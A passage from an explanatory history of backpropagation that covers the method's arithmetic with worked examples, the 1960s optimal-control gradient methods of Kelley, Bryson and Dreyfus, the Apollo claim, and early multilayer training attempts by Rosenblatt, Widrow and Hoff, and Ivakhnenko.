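# The history of backpropagation: its 1960s origins, its 1980s revival and the return of deep networks in 2006

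## What backpropagation computes and what inventing it could mean

Backpropagation is the central calculation in training nearly all artificial neural networks, the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence. A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, of which it may have a handful or many billions. Backpropagation calculates how much the network's error would rise or fall if each of those numbers changed slightly. A training program then shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the cycle, often many thousands of times.

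Researchers in flight control, numerical analysis, social science and cognitive psychology separately found parts of backpropagation between 1960 and 1986. The method became widely known after a 1986 paper in *Nature*, later lost favour, and came back after 2006, when researchers found new ways to train networks with many layers. People still disagree about who deserves the credit, and the argument intensified again when Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Much of that argument depends on what people mean by "backpropagation" and by "inventing" it, so this section explains the arithmetic first.

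Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that "backpropagation" can mean either a way of calculating derivatives or a whole training procedure that uses those derivatives to adjust the network. The narrower meaning is better for history, because people can train a network with derivatives obtained in some slower way, and can calculate derivatives backward for purposes unrelated to learning.

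### Units, weights and error

A network consists of units, each holding a single number, and connections between them. The units usually form layers. The input layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, and the output layer gives the answer. Any units in between are called hidden units, and a network with several layers of them is called a deep network.

Every connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection and adds up the products. Most networks also add an adjustable constant, the bias, which is trained like a weight. The unit then applies a fixed function to the total to get its own value. A linear unit passes the total on unchanged. A threshold unit gives 0 if the total is below some level and 1 if it is above. A sigmoid unit replaces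 the jump with a smooth rise from 0 to 1, and gives 0.5 when the total is 0. The forward pass computes the units' values in this way, layer by layer, from input to output.

Training needs examples, which are inputs paired with the outputs the network should give, called targets. It also needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), published in *Nature*, took half the squared difference between each output and its target and added these up over all outputs and all examples. Squaring makes an output that is too high count the same as one that is too low by the same amount. The half is there only to cancel a 2 later in the calculation.

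A derivative is a rate of change, and here the rate of interest is how fast the error E changes when one weight w changes and all the others stay put. The notation for it is ∂E/∂w. If ∂E/∂w is 3, raising w by 0.001 raises the error by about 0.003. The gradient is the full list of these rates, one for each weight. Gradient descent uses the list in the obvious way:

new weight = old weight − ε × ∂E/∂w

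where ε is a small positive number, the learning rate. Weights whose increase would raise the error go down, the others go up, and the weights that matter most move furthest. A program can do this after every example, or it can first add up the gradients over the whole set, as Rumelhart and his co-authors did. Either way the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings. Gradient descent can therefore settle in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although a much better set exists elsewhere.

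### The problem of the hidden unit

Learning is fairly easy if the inputs feed straight into the outputs. The target shows whether an output was too high or too low, and each weight leading into that output can be corrected in proportion to the input it carried. But such a network can only add up a separate contribution from each input. It needs hidden units for tasks such as detecting whether exactly one of two switches is on, because whether the first switch counts for or against depends on the position of the second.

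Hidden units are harder to train because, in the words of the *Nature* paper, their "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". A photograph may be labelled "cat", but the label doesn't specify whether the seventeenth hidden unit should have been at 0.2 or 0.9, so there is no difference between actual and desired values to work from. Rumelhart and colleagues observed that deciding when a hidden unit should be active amounts to deciding what it should represent.

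This is a case of the credit assignment problem, the problem of deciding how much each part of a system contributed to its success or failure. A chess player who loses after forty moves has the same problem, because the result alone does not identify the bad move.

### The backward pass

For each hidden unit, backpropagation computes the rate at which the final error would change if the unit's total input changed slightly, without needing a target for the unit. This rate is the unit's error signal, usually written δ. A positive δ means that a slightly lower total input would have reduced the error, while a δ near zero means that a small change would have made little difference.

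Two rules of differentiation are enough to find it, as the textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* notes. The linear rule covers sums of products. If a total contains the term a × w, the total changes a times as fast as w. The chain rule covers effects that pass through an intermediate quantity, for which we multiply the rates. If a total z changes 3 times as fast as a weight w, and the error changes 0.5 times as fast as z, then the error changes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as fast as w.

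Now write zⱼ for the total input to unit j, yⱼ for its output, and wᵢⱼ for the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j. Write s(zⱼ) for the slope of the unit's function at zⱼ, meaning how fast the output changes as the total changes. The derivation starts at the end of the network, with an output unit whose target is d. The error is half of (yⱼ − d)², so it changes at the rate yⱼ − d as the output changes. The output in turn changes at the rate s(zⱼ) as the total changes. By the chain rule,

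δⱼ = (yⱼ − d) × s(zⱼ)  (output unit)

Next comes a hidden unit j. Its output reaches the error only by way of the units it feeds. Take one of these, unit k. The total at k changes wⱼₖ times as fast as yⱼ, and the error changes δₖ times as fast as that total, so the effect along this route is wⱼₖ × δₖ. If unit j feeds several units, the effects add up:

δⱼ = s(zⱼ) × (sum over all k of wⱼₖ × δₖ)  (hidden unit)

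The second formula finds the error signals of one layer from those of the layer after it. Once the output layer is done, the last hidden layer follows, then the one before it, and so on back to the input. That order gives the method its name. The weights themselves need only one more multiplication each. The total zⱼ changes yᵢ times as fast as the weight wᵢⱼ, and so

∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = yᵢ × δⱼ

The rate for a weight is the number sent along its connection times the error signal of the receiving unit.

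The program has to keep the values from the forward pass because the backward pass uses them again. Each unit also needs a slope that can carry the error signal backward. A threshold unit's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so every error signal that passes through it becomes zero or undefined. A sigmoid unit with output y has a slope of y × (1 − y), which never exceeds 0.25, and multiplying many such factors can shrink the signal almost to nothing, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

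### A network with three weights

A small network shows the whole calculation. It has two inputs (1 and 3), one sigmoid hidden unit and one linear output unit. Both first-layer weights start at 0, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output is 2. The target is 0, and the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
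| Total input to the hidden unit | 0 × 1 + 0 × 3 | 0 |
| Output of the hidden unit | sigmoid of 0 | 0.5 |
| Output of the network | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Error | ½ × (1 − 0)² | 0.5 |
| Error signal of the output unit | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Gradient for the output weight | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Slope of the hidden unit | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Error signal of the hidden unit | 0.25 × 2 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient for the weight from input 1 | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
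| Gradient for the weight from input 3 | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first four lines are the forward pass and the rest are the backward pass. The two first-layer weights can affect the error only through the hidden unit, so the steps from that unit to the error are the same for both. The backward pass computes the hidden unit's error signal, 0.5, once and uses it twice. With a thousand inputs, it would still compute the signal once and use it a thousand times.

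All three gradients are positive, so all three weights should go down. With a learning rate of 0.1, they become −0.05, −0.15 and 1.95. A new forward pass gives an output of about 0.74 instead of 1, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.27. Calculating the new error from the gradients alone would have given 0.225. That calculation is exact only for vanishingly small steps, which is why training takes many small ones.

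A more obvious way to estimate the same gradient is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see how much the error changes. Raising input 3's weight from 0 to 0.01 lifts the error from 0.5 to about 0.5151, which gives a rate of about 1.51, close to the true 1.5. But each weight needs its own run, so three weights take four forward passes, counting the original one. According to *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a network with a million weights needs a million and one forward passes for each training example, while backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass, which take roughly the same amount of computation. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in their survey, *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, that a large change to the weight gives a poor approximation,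 while a very small one makes the computer subtract two almost equal numbers and lose accuracy to rounding. They expect neural networks to tolerate such inaccuracy, though, and regard the number of runs as the real obstacle.

### More than the chain rule

Everything above follows from the chain rule, so there may seem to have been little to invent. In an essay on the history of the method, Liu finds the chain rule in a Leibniz manuscript from November 1676, but nobody proposes Leibniz as the inventor of backpropagation. The textbook chapter describes the method as the chain rule applied systematically and treats the rest as details.

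How the chain rule is applied determines whether the calculation is feasible. The rule also allows one to trace every route from a weight to the error, multiply the rates along each route and add up the results, which gives the same answer. But in a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, and one output, a single weight leading into the first hidden layer can reach the output by 100⁹ routes, a 1 followed by eighteen zeros. The backward pass instead adds up what comes back to each unit from the next layer and passes on one number, so it deals with each of the roughly 90,000 connections between and after the hidden layers only once. Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that, for computations in general, the work of tracing routes typically grows exponentially with depth, whereas going backward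 takes only a small multiple of the work of the original computation, however many variables there are.

So a person could know the chain rule, and even write down a correct formula for the gradient of a multilayer network, without having an efficient way to calculate it. Having the efficient way is also different from seeing a use for it in neural networks, and from trying it out. When people credit someone with inventing backpropagation, they may have in mind any of these achievements:

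- The chain rule itself.
- Gradient descent in a multi-stage system, where early settings influence the result only by way of later stages. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, counts this as a topic of its own, which researchers had discussed since at least the early 1960s.
- An efficient backward pass through an arbitrary computation, including one in which a quantity skips some stages or feeds several later ones at once. The general procedure is the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, and backpropagation is what it becomes when the computation is a neural network followed by its error.
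- The proposal to apply such a backward pass to neural networks, with units smooth enough to have a useful slope.
- The first run on an actual network. A correct derivation leaves open whether training will be fast enough, or whether it will get stuck.
- The demonstration that hidden units trained in this way come to represent something useful about the task, which a falling error does not prove.
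- The publication from which other people learned the method.

Hinton drew a distinction of this kind in 2020. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA and a persistent critic of how the field assigns credit, had objected to an award for Hinton, and Synced (2020) reported Hinton's reply. Hinton denied ever claiming to have invented backpropagation, which people in other fields had invented long before David Rumelhart, the first author of the *Nature* paper, reinvented it. He claimed to have been the one to "clearly demonstrate that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations", and said that this had made the method popular. Readers can judge that claim without settling who first derived the equations.

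### Priority and influence

Credit assignment is a problem in writing history as well as in training neural networks. Schmidhuber (2022) begins *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* by calling machine learning "the science of credit assignment", then applies the term to people trying to understand how the world works, including academics.

Credit for an invention can refer to priority or to influence. Priority belongs to whoever found or published something first, whether or not anyone built on it, while influence depends on whose work others read, used and passed on. Liu contrasts "priority" with "paternity", and an early author can have the first without the second. The distinction matters for backpropagation because people kept rediscovering it. Griewank lists inventors of the backward calculation in chemical engineering, circuit design, numerical analysis and computer science,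 and includes himself, since he rediscovered it in the summer of 1987, months after the *Nature* paper appeared. Such a rediscovery has no priority, but it is independent of the earlier work.

Priority and influence also require different evidence. The best evidence of priority is a dated document that contains the actual calculation. People may publish a method years after finding it, and if only a recollection supports the earlier date, that date is less certain than the publication date. Evidence of influence has to show that knowledge of the work reached other people, for example through a citation from the time, a course, a conversation or a program that someone else ran. A citation added decades later shows that the work has gained recognition, but not that anyone had used it.

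For each episode from 1960 onward, we therefore need to ask which of the listed achievements it contains, what the evidence is, and who knew about it at the time. The earliest candidates come from engineers who wanted to calculate the best path for an aircraft or a rocket.

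## Flight paths and optimal control, 1960 to 1973

A pilot who wants to reach a given height in the shortest possible time needs a schedule of steering, because the best angle of climb changes with speed, height and weight. Each choice also affects the ones after it. Flying level for the first minute gains no height, but it may build up speed for a much faster climb later. Optimal control is the branch of mathematics for finding such schedules, and makers of missiles and aircraft had several uses for it in the 1950s.

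Arthur Bryson encountered a flight-path problem in 1952 at Hughes, where a range-safety officer wanted to know how far a missile could glide if its guidance failed after the motor burned out. The usual rule for gliders would have sent the missile into a loop. Bryson's colleague Richard Edwards wrote the equations, but the best analogue computers of the time could not solve them. Digital computers later made such problems manageable, provided that engineers had an efficient procedure. Henry Kelley of Grumman Aircraft published one in 1960 in *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths*, using the example of a solar-sail spacecraft travelling from Earth's orbit to that of Mars. Bryson, by then at Harvard, presented another in April 1961 in *A Gradient Method for Optimizing Multi-Stage Allocation Processes*. By Bryson's account, the two groups worked independently.

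### Running a flight forward and backward

The state of a flight is the set of numbers that describe the vehicle at one moment, such as its position, speed and weight. A control is a number that the pilot or autopilot can choose, such as the angle of climb. If we cut the flight into n stages, the state equation gives each state from the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at the start of a stage, uₜ is the control during that stage, and f stands for the laws of motion. The final cost J, such as the distance by which a rocket misses its target, depends on the last state, xₙ.

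The costate λₜ is the rate at which the final cost changes as the state xₜ changes, while the rest of the schedule stays the same. At the end of the flight it is just the slope of the cost. Every earlier costate follows from the one after it:

λₙ = ∂J/∂xₙ

λₜ = (∂f/∂xₜ) × λₜ₊₁

A small change in a control alters the next state, and the costate of that next state gives the effect on the final cost. The gradient for each control is therefore

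∂J/∂uₜ = (∂f/∂uₜ) × λₜ₊₁

An engineer can start from any plausible control schedule, calculate the flight forward and the costates backward, and then improve the controls by gradient descent. One backward run gives the gradient for all the controls, however many stages there are.

In an example flight of three stages, the next state is twice the present state plus the control. The state starts at 1, all three controls are 0, and the final cost is half the square of the final state, so the ideal final state is 0.

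| Stage | State before | Control | State after | Costate of the state after | Gradient for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Last | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Working down the table gives the states, and working back up gives the costates. The final cost is half of 8², or 32, and it changes 8 times as fast as the final state, so the last costate is 8. The last stage doubles its input, so the costate before it is 16, and the middle stage doubles that to 32. Raising a control raises the next state by the same amount, so the gradients equal the costates. The first control affects the cost most because the two later stages each double its effect.

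With a learning rate of 0.01, the controls become −0.32, −0.16 and −0.08. The final state falls from 8 to 6.32 and the cost from 32 to about 20. After ten such steps the cost is about 0.29. A learning rate of 0.1 would be too large because the first step would move the final state to −8.8, which is worse than leaving the controls at 0.

The doubling also shows a difficulty that arises in neural networks. Recht (2016), in *Mates of Costate*, notes that the gradients for early controls can grow exponentially in an unstable system, while in a stable one the early controls have little effect on the final state. If each stage halved the state, the costates would halve at every step backward, much as gradients vanish in a deep network.

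### What Pontryagin's school contributed

The theory behind costates was older than either gradient method. In *Optimal control*, Bryson (1996) traced the subject back to the calculus of variations in the seventeenth century. In the 1950s Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues in Moscow gave it the form that most control engineers learned. Under Pontryagin's principle, if only the final state matters, the best control at each moment minimizes the product of the costate and f. Some books reverse a sign and maximize the product instead, hence the common name "maximum principle". *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the principle helps by replacing a search over all possible schedules with a separate condition at each moment.

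The principle also covers controls with limits, for which the gradient need not be zero at the optimum. If the controls in the three-stage example must lie between −1 and 1, the best schedule sets all three to −1, which holds the state at 1 throughout. The costates are then 4, 2 and 1, so the gradients are not zero, but lowering the cost further would require controls below −1.

However, the principle only gives a condition that the best schedule must meet, and finding that schedule is a separate problem. The flight's starting state is known, but the costates are known only at the end. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, neither the forward nor the backward calculation can run alone. The forward one needs the costates to choose the controls, and the backward one needs the states. One could guess the first costate, run everything forward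 and check whether the final costate matches its known value, but a tiny error in the guess can grow enormously along the way.

Kelley and Bryson avoided this circle by starting with a guessed control schedule. Once the controls are fixed, the forward run needs no costates, and the backward run can use the states from the forward run. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, describe the same approach for neural networks. Nobody can solve the conditions for the best weights directly, so training repeats the forward and backward passes with imperfect weights. In this respect, the gradient methods of 1960 and 1961 are closer to backpropagation than Pontryagin's principle is, although both use the same costate equation.

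Real flights also had to end in a required state, such as a particular height and speed. In *A Steepest-Ascent Method for Solving Optimum Programming Problems*, Bryson and Denham (1962) used costates to find the best direction of change while respecting such conditions. Walter Denham had solved a problem of this kind at Raytheon in 1961, when he calculated the fastest climb for an aircraft. Each end condition needs its own backward run, in addition to the one for the cost. Training a network is simpler because the error is a single number and there are usually no other conditions to satisfy.

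Gradient methods slowed down as they approached the best schedule. In the 1960s Kopp and Moyer of Grumman worked with Analytical Mechanics Associates, the firm Kelley had co-founded, on a method that took second-order effects into account. It behaved much like a gradient method at first but converged faster towards the end.

### Dreyfus's derivation and the 1969 textbook

Control theorists often derived the costates with Lagrange multipliers. In the three-stage example, the last state equation can be written as 2x₂ + u₂ − x₃ = 0, and the other two take the same form. One multiplies the left side of each equation by its own unknown number λ and adds the products to the cost. The total still equals the cost because each product is zero. One then chooses the λs so that small changes in the states no longer affect the total. This requires λ₃ = x₃, λ₂ = 2λ₃ and λ₁ = 2λ₂, which are again 8, 16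 and 32.

Stuart Dreyfus, who had been a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, found a shorter derivation. In *The Numerical Solution of Variational Problems* (1962), he derived the formulas from the chain rule alone, without multipliers. The chain rule is enough because each state affects the final cost only through the next state. In *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (1990), Dreyfus observed that this was the derivation commonly found in the neural-network literature.

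Dreyfus also knew the main alternative well, having written a book on dynamic programming with Richard Bellman, who devised the method. Dynamic programming finds the best control for every state the vehicle might be in, which is far more informative than a single schedule but takes far more computation. If six numbers describe the state and each can take 100 values, there are a trillion states to consider at every stage. The gradient procedure follows one flight at a time, so the computation stays manageable, but it may settle in a local minimum.

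These methods soon reached a wide audience of engineers. In the summer of 1963, Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho, who would later sit on Paul Werbos's doctoral committee, taught a two-week course at Harvard to 100 people, most of them from industry. They turned their notes into *Applied Optimal Control* (1969), a 481-page textbook with exercises drawn from engineering problems. According to Recht, the book prominently features the derivation with Lagrange multipliers. It had more than 520 citations by early 1980. Yann LeCun, who had worked on backpropagation before finding the book, wrote in the late 1980s that its procedure was "identical to backpropagation", although the setting was control rather than machine learning.

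### From stages to layers

The correspondence that LeCun noticed is easy to set out for a network whose layers each feed only the next.

| Flight | Neural network |
|---|---|
| State at one stage | Values of all the units in one layer |
| Controls during a stage | Weights on the connections into the next layer |
| State equation | Forward pass through one layer |
| Final cost | Error |
| Costate | Rate at which the error changes with each unit's output |
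| Gradient for a control | Gradient for a weight |

A costate refers to a unit's output, whereas the error signal δ refers to its total input. The two differ by a factor equal to the unit's slope: in the earlier network with three weights, the hidden unit's error signal was 0.5, but its costate is 2. Otherwise, the calculations match exactly for an ordinary layered network and a single training example. Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000), in *On derivation of MLP backpropagation from the Kelley-Bryson optimal-control gradient formula*, describe backpropagation as a simplified version of the control formula. The control formula can, for instance, include a penalty for fuel use at every stage, whereas a network usually has an error only at the end.

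The scheme is harder to apply to many examples, because a flight schedule serves one flight from one starting point, while a network must use the same weights for every input. Suppose the three-stage system has to bring two starting states, 1 and −1, to 0 with the same schedule. With the controls at 0, the first flight ends at 8 and the second at −8, so their gradients cancel and no other fixed schedule does better.

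A rule that always sets the control to −k times the present state can do better. If k starts at 0, each stage contributes minus its state times the next costate to the gradient for k. For the start at 1, these contributions are −(1 × 32), −(2 × 16) and −(4 × 8), which add up to −96. The start at −1 also gives −96, because both its states and its costates have the opposite sign. Increasing k from 0 therefore improves both flights, and k = 2 brings both to 0. Weights in a network act like k, since they multiply the values passing through. When several stages share a setting, as they share k here, the gradient is the sum of their contributions.

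Dreyfus handled the many training examples by combining them into one large network with one output component for each example, which turns training into a standard control problem. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe training as many copies of one system running side by side under the same controls. Both descriptions are mathematically sound, but they cover only the training examples. A network also has to give good answers for inputs outside the training set, which a procedure for finding one flight path does not address.

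Dreyfus came closer to the network setting in *The Computational Solution of Optimal Control Problems with Time Lag* (1973). Schmidhuber credits that paper with adjusting the parameters of controllers in proportion to gradients calculated backward. This is more like adjusting k than adjusting a fixed schedule. With a time lag, a state can affect the system again several stages later. If the last stage of the three-stage example also adds the state from two stages back, which is 2, the final state becomes 10, and the two preceding costates, working backward, become 20 and 2 × 20 + 10 = 50. The extra 10 comes directly from the final stage. Backpropagation requires the same addition in a network with connections that skip a layer.

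Another difference is that aircraft move continuously, so the state and costate equations for a flight are usually differential equations, which a computer has to solve in steps. Doing this separately for each equation can make the gradient inaccurate. For example, a quantity may grow at a rate equal to its own size. Ten forward steps of length 0.1 multiply it by 1.1 each time, or by 2.59 overall, so any change in the starting value changes the final value by 2.59 times as much. If we apply the same stepping rule to the costate equation, we get 2.87 instead. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues show that a different rule for the costates, which uses the value at the later end of each step, recovers backpropagation exactly. Applying the chain rule to the steps the computer took gives the same result.

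### The Apollo claim

People often say that backpropagation steered Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, wrote in a 2018 essay that one of its early applications was to "optimize the thrusts of the Apollo spaceships". In 2025, the user pncnmnp asked on the discussion site Hacker News which paper this claim was based on. Others suggested several from the 1960s but did not settle on one, and one of them thought that Jordan had meant control theory in general.

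Apollo engineers used optimal control. In MathWorks' *The Apollo 11 Moon Landing*, an engineer recalls that George Cherry of the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory proposed an optimal controller for the spacecraft, at a time when the laboratory was an early user of techniques based on Pontryagin's principle. The Saturn V rocket's guidance program also relied on a steering formula from optimal control. But engineers had worked out these rules beforehand, and the onboard computers only had to apply them. The rules did not require a computer to run a trajectory forward and backward repeatedly.

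Planners on the ground may well have used gradient methods. *Conserved Quantities of Optimal Continuous-Thrust Trajectories in A Central Gravitational Field* (2026) lists Apollo trajectories among the applications of optimal control, a broader claim than Jordan's. The evidence connects Apollo with the theory that produced the Kelley-Bryson procedure, but does not establish that the procedure itself steered the spacecraft.

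### Whether backpropagation is the costate method

*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that in residual networks, whose layers each add a correction to the values they receive, "backpropagation is exactly this co-state equation." This is right about the backward pass, with the qualification about time steps. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) derive backpropagation as a costate equation for any network without loops, including those with connections that skip layers.

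Such a derivation shows what control theory can express today, which is more than control theorists had published by the early 1960s. Kelley and Bryson had gradient descent for a multi-stage system and an efficient way of carrying derivatives backward from stage to stage. Schmidhuber objects that these early methods used complete tables of how every number in one state affects every number in the next. They did not explicitly handle links across several stages, or save work where most of the entries were zero. Dreyfus's work on time lags addressed part of this in 1973. By then, Seppo Linnainmaa had described reverse differentiation for arbitrary programs.

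Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus were improving flight paths and other plans by adjusting quantities with a known physical or economic meaning. They did not propose training hidden units, run the procedure on a neural network, or ask what such units might come to represent. Their dated publications give them a strong claim to priority for the backward calculation. Their influence on control engineering is equally well documented, but their influence on neural networks is much weaker. Dreyfus wrote in 1990 that neural-network researchers had "rediscovered" the Kelley-Bryson formulas, which implies that those researchers had not learned them from control theory.

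## Attempts to train multilayer networks in the 1960s

While Kelley and Bryson were working on flight paths, other researchers were building machines that learned from examples. By 1962 several groups wanted to train networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. The control engineers' backward calculation would have helped, but none of these groups adopted it. There is no sign that they considered and rejected it, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Control engineers wrote about rockets and chemical plants in their own journals, which network researchers had little reason to read.

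Threshold units were a more definite obstacle. Most network builders of the 1960s used them, following Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 had described the nerve cell as a device that either fires or does not. The output of a threshold unit has zero slope, which blocks the backward pass.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, first described the perceptron in 1957. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he presented it as a brain model rather than an invention for recognizing patterns. The basic version has sensory units that detect light, association units that combine signals from several sensory units, and response units that give the answer. The association units would now be called hidden units.

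The best-known perceptron was the Mark I, which Rosenblatt's group built at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. It had 400 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units. The builders wired the photocells to the association units largely at random and left those connections fixed (Olazaran 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). During learning, electric motors changed only the connections to the response units, by turning adjustable resistors.

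If a response unit stayed off when it should have been on, the machine raised the weights from all the active association units by a fixed amount. If the unit was on when it should have been off, the machine lowered them. Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds a solution after a finite number of corrections, if one exists. Whether one exists depends on the random first layer, which the procedure cannot improve. The Mark I learned the 26 letters of the alphabet in a fixed position. When Rosenblatt's group tried to teach it two typefaces at once, its accuracy never exceeded about 85 per cent.

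### Back-propagating error correction

Rosenblatt devoted a chapter of the 1962 book to training the first layer as well. The association units, like all hidden units, had no targets. Rosenblatt required that the error assigned to a hidden unit depend only on the unit's own signals, its outgoing weights and the errors of the units it feeds. Backpropagation meets this requirement, because its formula for the error signal δ uses exactly those quantities.

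Rosenblatt's "back-propagating error correction procedure" sends back a much cruder signal than modern backpropagation does, consisting of votes on whether each hidden unit should turn on or off. Each hidden unit starts with an error of 0. For each response unit that gave the wrong answer, the procedure checks whether the hidden unit is on and whether its weight pushes the response in the right direction. A random draw then decides whether to add or subtract 1. If the total is positive, the procedure raises the weights on the hidden unit's active incoming connections by a fixed amount, and if the total is negative, the procedure lowers them.

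When a single response unit is wrong, there are four cases. The table compares each with what gradient descent would do if the hidden unit were smooth.

| Hidden unit | Effect of its weight on the response | Rosenblatt's correction | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Wrong direction | Turn it off, with probability p₁ | Lower its output |
| On | Right direction | None | Raise its output |
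| Off | Right direction | Turn it on, with probability p₂ | Raise its output |
| Off | Wrong direction | Turn it on, with probability p₃ | Lower its output |

The two methods agree in only two of the four cases. In the last case they act in opposite directions. Rosenblatt intended this, to keep units from becoming permanently inactive when some other pattern might need them. The votes also do not depend on the size of the weights, so a connection with a weight of 0.01 counts as much as one with a weight of 10. The procedure carries information about errors backward, but it does not compute a gradient.

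The random draws also served to make identical hidden units differ. Rosenblatt imagined a network with two sensory, two hidden and two response units, in which all the weights start out equal. The first sensory unit should switch on only the first response unit, and the second only the second. Both hidden units receive the same signals and have the same outgoing weights, so any rule without randomness changes them in the same way and they remain identical. Random corrections can separate them, and starting with unequal weights also avoids the problem.

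Rosenblatt then proved that the procedure finds a solution with probability 1 if there is one, as long as the three probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the weights into the response units stay within limits. This guarantee is weak because the proof relies on the first layer repeatedly reaching a suitable state by chance until it stays in one long enough for the second layer to finish learning. That could take an extremely long time. Rosenblatt acknowledged that changing every weight at random would also succeed eventually.

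Carl Kesler tested the procedure on two computers, a Burroughs 220 and an IBM 704, by training small networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Some of the networks had 20 hidden units for 40 patterns. With a fixed first layer, networks with 50 incoming connections per hidden unit did worse than networks with four. They did better than the four-connection networks when the first layer could also learn, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Too much change in the first layer made training unstable, because hidden units changed their behaviour before the response weights could adapt. The program therefore corrected the response weights first and sent a correction further back only if the answer was still wrong.

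Rosenblatt's group did train two layers on a computer, although on an easy task. Rosenblatt also suggested training a network on several tasks with one kind of picture, so that its first layer would adapt and the network would learn new tasks of that kind faster. But Olazaran points out that the list of unsolved problems at the end of the same book included finding an efficient way to train the earlier connections.

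### Widrow and Hoff's gradient rule

Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff, electrical engineers at Stanford, published a different learning rule in 1960. Their unit, the Adaline, gave an output of +1 or −1 depending on whether its total input was above or below 0. But they measured its error before the threshold, by comparing the target with the total:

new weight = old weight + ε × (target − total) × input

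This rule is gradient descent on half the squared difference between the target and the total. Widrow later said, in an account that Olazaran quotes, that the rule had existed for several months before anyone noticed that it followed a gradient.

A single unit shows why it matters where one measures the error. Suppose that both inputs are 1, both weights are 0.6 and the bias is −1.5. The total is −0.3, so the output is −1, but the target is +1. Raising one weight to 0.7 brings the total to −0.2, and the output is still −1. The error at the output has not changed, so its derivative with respect to that weight is zero. The derivative stays zero until the weight reaches 0.9, where the output jumps to +1, so below 0.9 it does not indicate whether the weight should go up or down.

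The total is 1.3 below the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Widrow-Hoff rule raises both weights to 0.73 and the bias to −1.37. The new total is 0.09, so the output is correct after one step.

This works only because the target applies directly to the unit's total. A hidden unit has no target, and its total affects later units only through the threshold, whose output usually stays the same when the total changes slightly. With a sigmoid in place of the threshold, a rise in the total from −0.3 to −0.2 changes the output from about 0.43 to 0.45. This slightly changes the input to later units, and the chain rule can relate that change to the final error.

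### Two layers at once

Widrow's group kept the threshold and looked for ways to train networks despite it. They combined several Adalines into a Madaline, in which the Adalines learned and a fixed majority vote gave the answer. If three of five Adalines voted −1 when the answer should have been +1, the machine trained only the one of those three whose total was closest to changing sign. This was possible because the fixed vote always made it clear in which direction an Adaline had to change. The group built a Madaline with 1,000 adjustable weights.

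They also tried networks in which the second layer could learn. The procedure changed as few first-layer units as possible, and changed the second layer only when no change to the first gave the right answer. Widrow reported in 1962 that it worked well in experiments, including one on a small network with three Adalines in the first layer and one in the second, but it was not based on a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran in an interview, "We tried to adapt layered neural nets, and never succeeded". The group moved on to adaptive antennas and filters, where the single-layer rule was very successful. Engineers later used that rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

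A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, had the same trouble with its Minos machine. Nils Nilsson of that group wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure existed for training all the layers. Charles Rosen, who led the project, told Olazaran that "everybody was aware of that problem."

In hindsight the missing step, using smooth units in the hidden layer, looks small. Widrow and Hoff had a gradient rule, and Rosenblatt's book includes a section on perceptrons with continuous response units. But smooth hidden units meant giving up the all-or-none neuron, and researchers didn't need them to train the response weights, since the rule for those weights worked well with thresholds.

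### Polynomial layers in Kiev

Alexey Ivakhnenko, a control theorist in Kiev, avoided the problem of the hidden unit by giving every unit a target. With Valentin Lapa, Ivakhnenko published a book on forecasting machines in 1965, and then developed the approach as the "group method of data handling". The units are small polynomials. A typical one takes two inputs, u and v, and computes

y = a + bu + cv + duv + eu² + fv²

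The program creates such a unit for every pair of inputs. It chooses the six coefficients by regression to bring y as close as possible to the final target. It then tests the units on held-out examples and discards those that do badly. The outputs of the remaining units become the inputs of the next layer, which the program fits in the same way. It stops adding layers when the error on the held-out examples stops falling.

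A single unit of this kind can detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, because u + v − 2uv is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Several layers can represent very complicated functions, because each layer can double the highest power in the formula.

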